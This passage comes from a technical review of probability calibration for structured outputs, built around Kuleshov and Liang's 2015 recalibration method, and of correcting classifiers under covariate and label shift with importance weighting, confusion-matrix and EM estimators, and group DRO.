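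The definition of calibration then pools all these events. Draw an input x and its correct output y from the data, and pick an event E at random from I(x). The forecaster F(x, E) is perfectly calibrated if

P(y ∈ E | F(x, E) = p) = p

For letters, calibration means that 90% of those predicted with a confidence of 0.9 must be right, counting every position in every word. The definition is the same as for yes-or-no questions, except that the input is the pair (x, E) and the label is whether E is true. The loss decomposition therefore still applies.

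Pooling events can hide errors in the individual probabilities, and Kuleshov and Liang give an extreme example. An output has two labels. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is always 1. A forecaster assigns a probability of 0.75 to each label being 1. Across both events it is perfectly calibrated, because 75% of them are true, but it is wrong about each, since the true frequencies are 50% and 100%. They warn that a user who looked only at the first label "might be sorely disappointed".

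Kuleshov and Liang told the conference's reviewers that pooling is safe as long as users ask about the different types of event in roughly the same proportions as in the recalibration data. Suppose a user of the coin example asks about the first label nine times out of ten. Events with a confidence of 0.75 will then be true only 55% of the time, although neither the inputs nor the labels have changed. To fix this, developers have to suspect that position matters and give the forecaster each event's position, so that it can return 0.5 for the first label and 1 for the second.

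The forecaster also scores each event separately, so its probabilities for one input may be inconsistent. It could give a whole word a higher probability than the word's first letter, which is impossible for true probabilities. One reviewer complained that the example probabilities in the draft seemed inconsistent in a similar way.

### The recalibration procedure

The method needs a trained model and a recalibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the model did not train on. It has four steps:

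1. Choose the events of interest I(x) and a few features φ(x, E) that might indicate whether an event is true.
2. Run the model on every example in the recalibration set and compute the features of each event.
3. Use the correct outputs to label each event true or false.
4. Fit a forecaster that predicts these true-or-false labels from the features with the smallest squared loss.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 handwritten words for recalibration and wants to know how likely the model is to have read a whole word correctly. A natural feature is the margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's best and second-best readings. A large margin means the model had no close alternative. For a new word, the k-nearest-neighbours method finds, say, the 100 recalibration words with the most similar margins. If the model read 83 of those correctly, the forecaster returns 0.83. A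 decision tree instead divides the range of margins into regions and returns the share of recalibration words in the new word's region that the model read correctly.

The decomposition explains why minimising squared loss leads to calibration. If a forecaster returns 0.9 for events that occur 70% of the time, changing that output to 0.7 reduces the calibration error and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. The forecaster with the lowest possible loss therefore has no calibration error. Finding that forecaster would take unlimited data, and a finite recalibration set forces a compromise between precise frequency estimates and sharpness. When the true frequency is 80%, an estimate from 100 neighbours has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Using 1,000 neighbours would reduce this to 1.3 points, but it would also group words that are easy for the model with words that are hard for it,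 which reduces sharpness.

The features determine how sharp the forecaster can be. Even with no useful features, the procedure produces a calibrated forecast, which is the model's average accuracy. Kuleshov and Liang recommend using only a few features because recalibration sets are usually small. They also sort features by how much computation they require. The features that require the least come from simple classifiers that label each letter or region on its own. Others require finding the model's best output, and those that require the most computation use the marginal probability of each label, which is impractical to compute exactly in some models. A feature can also add information that the original model lacks, such as whether a string of letters is an English word.

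### Three experiments

Kuleshov and Liang tested the procedure on three tasks, starting with a simple version that used 100 nearest neighbours and had the margin as its only feature.

The CIFAR-10 task has one label per image, which makes it a simple special case of structured prediction. Kuleshov and Liang trained a linear classifier on 38,000 images, used 2,000 for recalibration and tested on 20,000. The classifier was 75% accurate, and they calibrated the probability that its top answer was right. They compared their procedure with an older method that calibrates ten separate "this class or not" classifiers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Their procedure had a lower squared loss than the older method's 20.1. They concluded that it is better to calibrate the event a user cares about than to estimate every class probability first. This is only one comparison on one dataset,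 and a reviewer objected that the paper compared its method with too few existing ones.

The handwriting task used words written by 150 people, with 2,000 words for training, 2,000 for testing and 1,000 for recalibration in the simple version. The model read 84% of letters correctly but only 45% of whole words. The scene task used 600 photographs for training, 500 for testing and 300 for recalibration. The model labelled about 100 regions in each photograph as "person", "tree" or one of 19 other types, and got 78% of regions right. Kuleshov and Liang also used this task to test whether the procedure works when developers can only approximate the model's probabilities.

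Kuleshov and Liang sorted the forecasts into ten bins and compared the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that were true. The recalibrated forecasts tracked the true frequencies well on all three tasks. Kuleshov and Liang then varied the features on the two structured tasks. The table gives the squared loss before recalibration and after recalibration with all features. Squared loss on a probability cannot exceed 1, so the published figures are presumably multiplied by 100. For comparison, the table also gives a(1 − a), the loss from always stating the model's average accuracy a.

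| Event | Model's accuracy | Loss, model's own probabilities | Loss, always stating average accuracy | Loss, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter is right | 84% | 30.2 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Whole word is right | 45% | 21.0 | 24.8 | 4.0 |
| Region label is right | 78% | 67.0 | 17.2 | 14.0 |

The loss fell most for scene labels, from 67.0 to 14.0, but mostly because the model's own probabilities were so bad. They did much worse than a constant forecast of 78% for every region. Compared with that forecast, recalibration lowered the loss by less than a fifth, and the result for letters is similar. The recalibrated probabilities matched observed frequencies, but they gave users only limited help in telling which letters or regions the model got wrong.

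For whole words, recalibration reduced the loss by 84% relative to the constant forecast. Nearly all of this came from two easily computed features, the length of the word and whether it was in a dictionary, which achieved a loss of 4.2 on their own. The margin alone achieved 13.1. Kuleshov and Liang describe the words as all eight characters long. If so, length could hardly have helped, and most of the improvement must have come from the dictionary feature. If people write only English words, a reading that is not an English word must be a mistake. The handwriting model could not use this fact because it considered only letters and their immediate neighbours.

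Features that take little compute also did well on scenes. Scores from simple classifiers applied to each region separately gave a loss of 14.7, slightly better than the 15.9 from features based on marginals.

Finally, Kuleshov and Liang varied the size of the recalibration set for letters, up to 2,000 words. Sharpness stayed about the same, while the calibration error soon fell below 0.001, or a typical gap of about 3 percentage points between the stated probability and the true frequency. They concluded that developers can always recalibrate with enough data.

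### Whether users need calibrated probabilities

One reviewer was "somewhat skeptical and confused" about the paper's purpose. The reviewer argued that calibration makes sense for a weather forecast because people want the probability, but that people who use speech recognition want the words. The reviewer asked why they should be happier with a better-calibrated system if it became less accurate as a result.

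This method adds a confidence score and leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the concern about losing accuracy mostly does not apply. Accuracy can fall only because developers set aside some labelled examples for recalibration instead of using them for training.

Kuleshov and Liang replied that patients and doctors do want to know the probability that a diagnosis is right. Even when users never see a probability, a program can use it to decide what to do. Apple's voice assistant Siri, for instance, has to decide whether it has understood a command or should ask the user to clarify a word. The reviewer accepted that a system should estimate its uncertainty but still saw no reason for the estimate to be calibrated.

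The reviewer had a point about any single, fixed decision. Suppose that carrying out the wrong command is five times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. With calibrated probabilities, the assistant should act whenever its confidence is above 80%. With an uncalibrated score, developers could find an equally good cut-off by testing on labelled data, because only the ranking of the commands matters. Calibration becomes more useful when the stakes vary. If a new command moves money and a mistake is a hundred times as bad as a question, developers can calculate that the cut-off for calibrated probabilities is 99% without running new trials. Kuleshov and Liang also mention systems that pass results between components from different suppliers. One component can combine another's probabilities with its own only if both sets are calibrated.

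### One distribution throughout

All of these results assume that the distribution of the data does not change. When a reviewer asked whether the features had the same distribution in training and testing, Kuleshov and Liang replied that they made the usual i.i.d. assumption that all inputs and outputs come from one distribution P, so the distribution of the features and events computed from them is also fixed. The paper does not discuss distribution shift, and the recalibration and test examples in its experiments come from the same datasets.

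Kuleshov and Liang suggest that calibrated handwriting recognition could help sort mail, but mail is full of surnames and street names. If a forecaster had learned from the dictionary feature to give low confidence to any string outside the dictionary, it would do so for names that aren't listed there, even when the program had read them correctly.

The paper entered the discussion of distribution shift a year later, when Amodei and colleagues cited it in their research agenda while considering what a system should do after detecting unfamiliar inputs. The system could ask a person for help, but when the output has many parts, it may be unclear what to ask. Calibrated confidence in each part would help, since a program could ask about one doubtful letter instead of returning the whole page. Amodei and colleagues called this work promising but said much remained to be done. Their proposal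 needs more than the 2015 method guarantees, because the confidence scores would have to be right on inputs that differ from the recalibration set. They suggested testing this in speech recognition by training a system on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence stays calibrated on noisy and accented speech.

Liang worked on changing conditions in a separate project, "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness", which received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. As described by Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, the recommended amount was $255,160. The proposal criticised the "tacit assumption" that training and test conditions are similar, which can fail when users' preferences change or a sensor goes dark. It had three parts:

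- **Minimax training:** Choose a model that does as well as possible in the worst case across a whole family of distributions, instead of one that does well on a single distribution.
- **Moment-based learning:** Infer the hidden process behind the data from statistical averages, the approach behind a tensor method that Kuleshov and Liang developed with Arun Chaganty.
- **Failure detection:** Test during use whether the assumptions of the other two parts still hold, and switch to a safe fallback if they don't.

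Calibration is not one of the three, and the 2015 paper acknowledges other funding, but the two projects share an aim. In an interview accompanying the grant description, Liang asks what anyone is supposed to do with "an 80 percent reliable system", and says that a system should admit when it does not know how many painkillers a user should take. In one paper from the grant, Khani and colleagues went further than calibration and described a program that translates questions into formal queries and either answers correctly or abstains. That guarantee holds only under the paper's modelling assumptions, although the method also worked on a standard set of questions about US geography.

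Calibration became an explicit topic of Liang's safety research in the next grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), the foundation recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and about three graduate students. Liang planned to start with some of four topics. One was "knowing what you don't know", or machine learning that is calibrated and aware of its uncertainty. The others were resistance to attacks, verifying that software does what its designers intended, and giving systems their goals in ordinary language.

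### Later recalibration methods

The most direct extension is Jagannatha and Yu's *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* (2020), which applied events of interest to neural networks that process text. An event could be the network correctly labelling every word in a sentence by part of speech, finding a name in a document, or picking out the passage that answers a question. Jagannatha and Yu ran the network ten times, with random parts of it switched off each time, and used its average confidence and how much its confidence varied between runs as features.

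They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions binned by confidence. The error fell from 35.1% to 1.8% for whole-sentence labelling with the language model BERT, and from 20.1% to 1.7% for questions about one set of medical records. The new scores also slightly improved how the networks chose between their own candidate answers, with accuracy on a standard question-answering test rising from 79.8% to 80.0%.

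Jagannatha and Yu found a real instance of the coin problem. If a network gets 60% of sentences right, its top choices include only 60% of the correct outputs, so they added its second and third choices to the recalibration data to get more true events. When they tested the forecaster on top choices alone, the calibration error for names in news articles was 17.1%, up from 2.4% without the extra choices. Lower-ranked choices are usually wrong even when the network gives them similar confidence, so the forecaster had learned frequencies from a different mix of events. Adding each choice's rank as a feature reduced the error to 2.0%. Features could not correct for a change in the data in the same way, and when the medical records came from a different source, the best variant still had an error of 11.7%.

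Structured outputs remain hard to calibrate. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026) presents a model that finds entities such as people and organisations in text, the relations between them, and the events they take part in. Its training gives less weight to candidates that should receive no label, which distorts its probabilities. Correcting for this reduced the average calibration error from 0.25 to 0.10 for relations and from 0.33 to 0.23 for entities. For the participants and other details of events, the error was still 0.39 after the correction, down from 0.51.

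The choice of event matters more for chatbots because they can express one answer in many ways. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" a probability of 0.4, its confidence in the answer is 0.9. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) formalises this with a function B that sorts texts into categories, such as all phrasings of one answer. A model is "B-confidence-calibrated" if its probabilities for these categories match how often they are right, and a language model may be calibrated for one choice of B but not another. A claim that a language model is calibrated must therefore specify the categories, much as Kuleshov and Liang's definition needs a set of events.

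Kuleshov later worked on forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature. These are often given as intervals, and a calibrated 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. In 2018, he published a method with Fenner and Ermon that corrects such intervals by relabelling them. If a model's 90% intervals contain only half of the true values in the recalibration data, while its 99% intervals contain 90% of them, the method relabels the 99% intervals as 90% intervals. This gives the right coverage on average, but it makes the same correction to every forecast, including those that were already fine.

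Kuleshov and Deshpande (2021), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, aimed for a stricter property, distribution calibration, which requires that among all the cases given a particular forecast, the outcomes follow the forecast distribution. Their procedure resembles the one from 2015. They summarise each forecast with a few numbers and use a held-out calibration set to train a small network that predicts the outcome's distribution from that summary. In one of their examples, the correction widens only the model's wide intervals. The proof again assumes that the calibration data come from the same distribution as later data.

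Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, found that both of these methods can fail for the outcomes that matter most. Their "events of interest" are ranges of outcomes, such as electricity prices below zero, which can occur when generation exceeds demand. They require the average predicted probability of each range to match how often outcomes fall in it. When an outcome falls in a range, the forecast must also have correctly described the spread of values within that range. To achieve this, they divide all possible outcomes into ranges, apply the 2018 method separately within each, and rescale the results so that the probabilities match the observed frequencies.

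They tested the method on hourly German electricity prices in 2019 and 2020. Overall calibration was very good for every method, including the uncorrected original model. Prices were negative in only 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020, so errors in those hours hardly affected the overall figure.

| Method | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
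| 2018 method | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 0.0006 | 0.1290 |
| Wessel and Allen | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |

All the methods predicted roughly the right number of negative prices, but the first three predicted that prices would fall further below zero than they did. Wessel and Allen's correction reduced that error by a factor of twelve compared with the original model, but made the forecasts slightly less accurate overall. The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the correction, and extends to new data only if they come from the same distribution. In the electricity test, Wessel and Allen refitted the correction every week on the previous six months of forecasts and prices. Weekly refitting is practical in a market that publishes the true price within about a day, but much less practical in a hospital that must wait for a confirmed diagnosis.

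## Correcting for a known kind of shift

Researchers can use unlabelled inputs from p*, such as the records of new patients awaiting a confirmed diagnosis, to correct a classifier if they know what the shift left unchanged. If p(y|x) stayed the same, they can give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new inputs. If p(x|y) stayed the same, they can infer the new class proportions from the classifier's predictions. Neither correction needs labels from deployment, but without them researchers can't directly check the corrected classifier's accuracy.

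### Weighting old examples under covariate shift

Take a loss ℓ(x, y) that is 1 when the classifier gets an example wrong and 0 when it gets it right, so that the average loss is the error rate. Under covariate shift the same p(y|x) applies before and after, and the error rate in deployment is

E*[ℓ] = Σ p*(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x, y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p0(x) turns this into an average over the old distribution:

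E*[ℓ] = Σ p0(x) p(y|x) · [p*(x)/p0(x)] · ℓ(x, y) = E0[w(x) ℓ(x, y)]

The ratio w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x) is the importance weight. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on the 900 younger patients in a test set and 70% accurate on the 100 older ones. Its unweighted test accuracy is 92.5%. If half the patients in deployment are older, each older patient in the test set gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each younger one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted accuracy is 82.5%, which will be the classifier's accuracy on the new patients if p(y|x) has not changed.

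Developers can also train with these weights, as Shimodaira (2000) proposed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Training then puts the most emphasis on fitting the examples that will be common in deployment.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a few examples carry most of the weight. Suppose the test set had only ten older patients in 1,000. Each would get a weight of 50, and one more mistake among the ten would lower the estimated accuracy by five percentage points. The standard error would be about 7 points, compared with 0.7 for the unweighted accuracy. About 27 labelled patients from deployment would give an equally precise estimate.

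Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. With a cap of 10, and the other weights raised so that the average stays at 1, the ten older patients would make up a tenth of the total weight instead of half. The estimated accuracy would be 92.5%, ten percentage points too high.

Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of patients who are absent from the old data. If a tenth of the new patients are children and the test set has none, p0(x) is zero for children and the ratio is infinite. A classifier that is 90% accurate on adults could then be from 81% to 91% accurate overall, depending on its accuracy on children. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, describe infinite weights as "not fixable in general".

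### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know p0(x) or p*(x), so they must estimate the ratio from samples of old and new inputs. Estimating each density and dividing works poorly, because a small error in a small denominator produces a large error in the weight. It can also be needlessly hard. If old and new patients differ only in age, the ratio depends only on age, even though each density depends on every measurement in the record.

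One alternative is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, an input to which it assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Lipton and colleagues object that when the second classifier is a logistic regression, nothing guarantees that the weights are correct. Kernel mean matching instead chooses weights for the old examples directly, so that their weighted average matches the average of the new inputs across a very large set of features. The method compares every pair of examples, and Lipton and colleagues could not run a version of it on more than about 8,000 examples.

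All such methods need far more data as the number of input variables grows. Feng and Tian present a result by Kpotufe for an estimator that counts the old and new inputs near each point. If the true ratio changes smoothly, the estimator's average error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the size of the smaller sample and d is the number of variables. Halving the error takes eight times as much data with one variable and about 4,000 times as much with ten. Photographs have thousands of pixel values, though the relevant d can be smaller if the inputs vary in only a few ways.

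Reweighting may be the wrong correction even when the weights are accurate, because investigators can't confirm the covariate shift assumption from unlabelled inputs. In Butler and colleagues' sepsis example, the investigators needed labels from the second hospital to find that reweighting had barely helped.

### When training needs weights

A model needs no importance weights in training if it can represent the true p(y|x) exactly. The true probabilities give the lowest possible expected log loss at every input, so they are the best choice however often each input occurs. Unweighted training will find them with enough data, while weighting would only add noise.

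Feng and Tian cite a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that makes this precise for models fitted by maximum likelihood. The extra loss in deployment is at most of order

Tr(I* · I0⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training examples, and I0 and I* measure how much information the old and new inputs carry about each of the model's parameters. The bound is large if deployment depends on a parameter that the training data barely determine. For example, a model trained almost entirely on 40-year-olds cannot learn the effect of age well, even if its formula for that effect has the right form.

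The weights matter when a model is only an approximation, as real models usually are. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly unweighted training can fail. The following example illustrates their construction with invented figures. Developers choose between two models that predict a probability. The first is off by 0.1 on every input, for a squared error of 0.01. The second is exactly right on 96% of training inputs and off by 0.49 on the other 4%, for an average squared error of 0.0096. Unweighted training selects the second model, however much data is available. If the deployment inputs all come from that 4%, the second model's squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the first.

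The largest importance weight in this example is 25, and the error grew by the same factor. Amortila and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. Even if some available model is never off by more than ε, ordinary training can still produce a model with a squared error of almost Cε² in deployment, where C is the largest weight. The shift also divides the effective sample size by C, which increases the error further when there are few examples. Collecting more data makes up for the smaller effective sample size, but it doesn't remove the error of almost Cε².

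With correct weights, training would have counted only the difficult 4% and picked the first model. But estimating the weights requires inputs from p*, which developers may not have before release. Amortila and colleagues therefore propose disagreement-based regression, which needs no information about deployment. It compares each pair of models only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold, and picks the model that does best in its least favourable comparison. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 excludes the 96% of inputs on which the two models differ by only 0.1, and the first model is clearly more accurate on the remaining 4%. With enough data, the squared error in deployment is at most a constant times ε², regardless of C. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate models and a threshold at least three times ε, so developers need some idea of how good their best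 model is.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, caution that weighted training may be problematic for large neural networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data. If a network can fit every training example almost perfectly, its loss is close to zero however the examples are weighted, so the weights have little influence on which solution it reaches.

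### Inferring the class mix from the classifier's answers

Lipton and colleagues introduce label shift with the example of a program that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August on the previous year's patients, 0.1% of whom had pneumonia. For several months it classifies about 0.1% of new patients as having pneumonia, but in January the figure rises to 5%. Because the program has not changed, the patient population must have, though the true prevalence may not be 5%. Lipton and colleagues suspect it is higher, because a program trained when pneumonia was rare tends to classify doubtful cases as negative.

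We can calculate the prevalence of pneumonia in January from the program's known error rates. Suppose it detects 60% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 0.04% of other patients, which is consistent with its 0.1% in August. If the prevalence in January is q, the share of positive answers is 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a prevalence of about 8.3%.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. Write ŷ for the classifier's answer. Since label shift leaves p(ŷ|y) unchanged, for every possible answer

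p*(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) p*(y), summing over the classes y

Developers know p(ŷ|y) from the old test set and can count how often each answer occurs in deployment. With k classes, this gives k equations for the k unknown shares p*(y). Lipton and colleagues write them as μ = Cw, where μ lists the frequency of each answer in deployment, C is the confusion matrix of joint frequencies p0(ŷ, y) on the old data, and w lists the ratios p*(y)/p0(y). Inverting the matrix gives w = C⁻¹μ. They call the method Black Box Shift Estimation because it uses only the classifier's answers, and it works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966 for imperfect screening tests.

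The classifier from earlier, which gets 98% of class A and 60% of class B right, answers "B" for 7.8% of inputs when the mix is 90% A and 10% B. Suppose that figure rises to 31% in deployment. If q is the new share of class B, then

0.02(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.31

so q is 50%. The classifier's accuracy has therefore dropped from 94.2% to 79%, and its developers have found this out without a single new label. Simply counting the "B" answers would have put class B at 31%.

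Two kinds of sampling error affect this estimate. With 1,000 deployment inputs, the 31% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which becomes 2.5 points in q because the equation divides by 0.58, the difference between the two rates. If developers measured the 60% on only 100 examples of class B, that adds a standard error of about 4 points in q, which more unlabelled data will not reduce.

A poor classifier makes the problem worse. If it answered "B" for 30% of class B and 20% of class A, the equation would divide by the difference, 0.1, and 1,000 inputs would leave a standard error of about 14 points. If the two rates were equal, the matrix would have no inverse and the mix could not be estimated from the answers. Lipton and colleagues' error bound depends on a general form of this difference, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. Developers can compute it from old data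 before they rely on the method.

A rare class can leave a row of zeros in the matrix. For example, if only 0.1% of the training examples are pneumonia, the program may never rate pneumonia the most likely diagnosis. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the program's probabilities instead of counting its answers, or merging classes that it cannot separate. They also recommend collecting equal numbers of training examples from each class where possible, which keeps the ratios in w from becoming very large.

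The estimates can also be negative. If only 1% of inputs get the answer "B", the equation gives class B a share of −1.7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because a negative weight would reward the new model for its mistakes. A small negative value could be sampling noise, but a large one shows that p(x|y) has changed.

Once developers have the weights, they can retrain the classifier with each example weighted by its class. This can do harm if the class mix has not changed, so Lipton and colleagues advise testing for a shift first. They use a standard statistical test to compare the classifier's outputs on old and new data. When they removed half the examples of one digit from a training set of handwritten digits, comparing outputs detected the change more reliably than testing the images themselves.

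### Adjusting the probabilities without retraining

Developers can also leave the classifier alone and correct its probabilities. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives

p*(y|x) = [p*(y)/p0(y)] · p0(y|x) / Σ [p*(j)/p0(j)] · p0(j|x), summing over the classes j

The formula multiplies each class's old probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, and the denominator makes the results sum to 1. Suppose a classifier trained on the 90/10 mix gives an input a 30% probability of being B. If the classes are now equally common, the formula multiplies B's probability by 5 and A's by 0.56, so the corrected probability of B is 79% and the best answer changes from "A" to "B". The classifier should now answer "B" whenever its original probability for B exceeds 10%.

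Acting on an uncorrected probability can be dangerous. Stucchio considers an invented disease that is fatal without treatment, and a treatment that kills 5% of patients through an allergy. Doctors should treat anyone whose risk of having the disease exceeds about 5.3%. They set their cut-off at the score that corresponds to this risk when 1% of patients have the disease. If an outbreak raises that share to 10%, a patient with the same score has a risk of nearly 40%. Doctors who keep the old cut-off will leave patients just below it untreated.

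The correction also matters when a class becomes rarer. In another of Stucchio's examples, a fraud-detection system drives away so many fraudsters that fraud falls from 10% to 1% of transactions, which lowers the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent from 50% to about 8%.

The formula requires the new class mix, which developers usually don't know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

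1. Correct every new input's probabilities with the formula, using the current estimate of the class mix.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all new inputs, and use the result as the next estimate.

The first estimate is the training mix. If the 98%/60% classifier has only two scores, one for each answer, each score is the share of inputs with that answer that belong to B. At the old mix, the scores are 4.3% for "A" and 76.9% for "B". With 31% "B" answers in deployment, the estimated share of class B rises from 10% to 27%, then to 37%, 43%, 46% and 48%, and eventually settles at 50%, the same estimate that the confusion matrix gave.

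Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of medical records. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then removed cases from the test data until one class made up 20%. The table shows results averaged over 100 networks for each dataset.

| Data | Estimated share, EM | Estimated share, confusion matrix | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, after EM | Accuracy, true mix known |
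|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM gave the better estimate of the class mix on two of the three datasets. Its corrections recovered most of the accuracy that knowing the true mix would have gained. The gain was small for breast cancer, where the networks were already over 91% accurate and few cases were doubtful enough for a new mix to change their classification. On artificial data, correcting for a shift that had not happened lowered accuracy only from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues still recommend a likelihood-ratio test before any correction. In ten runs at each class mix, their test detected every real change and raised no false alarms.

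*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Latinne et al., 2001), an earlier conference paper by the same group, applied the procedure to labelling maps from remote-sensing data. The mix of classes varies widely from place to place, since a city has little forest and a rural area has few buildings. The correction raised the classification rate of a simple logistic regression by 5.8%.

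### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats the classifier's scores as true probabilities under p0, and its estimates are wrong if they are not. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves. A classifier that answers according to which side of the midpoint an input falls on is right 84% of the time if the curves are two standard deviations apart. Suppose it claims a confidence of 95%. If one class grows to 90% of the data, 77.2% of inputs will get that class as their answer, and EM will look for the share q that satisfies

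0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.772

The equation gives 80%, which is ten points too low. With the correct confidence of 84%, it gives 90%. The error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so an overconfident classifier does the most damage when the shift is large and the correction is most needed.

Garg and colleagues prove that the error of EM's estimate has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of deployment inputs. The other is proportional to the calibration error on the old data, so more unlabelled data would not reduce it. They also report earlier experiments in which EM did worse than the confusion-matrix method with ordinary neural networks, but much better after recalibration.

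Recalibrated scores do better because they contain more information than the answers alone. The confusion matrix treats an input with a 51% probability of being B the same as one with a 99% probability, since both get the answer "B". Garg and colleagues show that building the matrix amounts to a crude recalibration that replaces each score with the average frequency for its answer. The result is calibrated but less sharp, and they cite Kuleshov and Liang on this loss of information.

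To check that this explained the difference, they ran EM with the crude scores from the confusion matrix, and it did about as well as the matrix method. With finer recalibrated scores, EM's mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The tests covered simulated bell curves, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 simulated datasets for each setting. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, found a similar pattern in simulations. Of the methods he compared, the plain confusion-matrix method gave the widest confidence intervals and maximum likelihood gave some of the narrowest. A more accurate classifier narrowed the intervals further.

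For EM to work in general, the scores must be jointly calibrated, meaning that among all inputs with the same full list of class probabilities, each class occurs as often as its listed probability. Garg and colleagues show that calibrating each class separately is not enough. Joint calibration is hard with many classes, so they used an approximation that rescales a network's scores and adds a correction for each class.

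If the scores are jointly calibrated on the old data, developers can correct them for label shift without starting again. The distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so a class that becomes five times as common contributes five times as many inputs at every score. The formula of Saerens and colleagues adjusts the scores for this change, and the adjusted scores are calibrated under p* if the class mix used is correct. Kuleshov and Liang's procedure could achieve this without assuming label shift, but it would need new labels.

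### When the inputs within a class have also changed

The experiments by Lipton, Garg and Saerens and their colleagues favour these methods because they created shifts by resampling or removing examples by class, which guarantees that p(x|y) stays the same. Real shifts often change several things at once. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, proves that with unlimited data both the confusion-matrix method and EM recover the exact class mix under label shift, but warns that this need not hold for other shifts.

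The 98%/60% classifier shows how wrong the estimates can be. In the table, the old mix is always 90% A and 10% B. The developers assume that only the mix has changed and apply the confusion-matrix method.

| What really changed | "B" answers | B's share, estimated | B's share, true | Accuracy, estimated | Accuracy, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B grows to 50% | 31.0% | 50.0% | 50% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
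| Accuracy on B falls to 36% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 10% | 95.8% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy on A falls to 90% | 15.0% | 22.4% | 10% | 89.5% | 87.0% |
| B grows to 50% and accuracy on it falls to 36% | 19.0% | 29.3% | 50% | 86.9% | 67.0% |

In the second row, a harder subtype has become more common within class B. The classifier misses more of class B, and the method treats the missing "B" answers as a fall in B's share, so its accuracy estimate rises when the true accuracy has fallen. In the last row, the two changes partly cancel out in the number of "B" answers, and the method overstates accuracy by 20 points.

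Developers could not have found the mistake from the answers alone, because any share of "B" answers between 2% and 60% fits some class mix. Lipton and colleagues propose checking the label shift assumption by weighting the old examples by the estimated ratios w and comparing their features with those of the new inputs. If label shift holds, the two should match apart from sampling error. A clear mismatch refutes the assumption, but a match does not prove it. Stucchio gives an extreme case in which fraudulent transactions come to look exactly like legitimate ones. The scores then have the same distribution whether 1% or 50% of transactions are fraudulent, so no method can recover the share from them.

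Some methods make a weaker assumption than label shift. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and assumes that only their shares change. This method would cover the case in the second row of the table if it identified the easy and hard subtypes of class B. It would need more than the classifier's answers, because the share of "B" answers alone cannot determine how common each subtype is.

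Stucchio's own method assumes that the common class stays the same and lets the scores of the rare class change moderately, with a penalty for moving far from their old distribution. In one simulation where the rare class's scores had changed considerably, the method estimated that the class made up 2.25% of the data, close to the true 2.34%. In further experiments, holding the distribution of scores fixed usually gave a better estimate of the class mix, even when that distribution had changed, but it gave worse probabilities for individual cases. Stucchio does not consider the method ready for production because its optimiser often fails to converge and he cannot yet say how large a change it can handle.

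## Training for the worst case

Reweighting and EM both need inputs from p*, and developers may have to release a model before they have any. Developers can still list the groups that the model might encounter and train it to do as well as possible on the group where it does worst. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The minimax training in Liang's grant proposal, which Kumar describes, is based on this approach.

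### A bound that holds for every mix

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with Liang among the authors, treat the training data as a mixture of known groups. Their method, group DRO, looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

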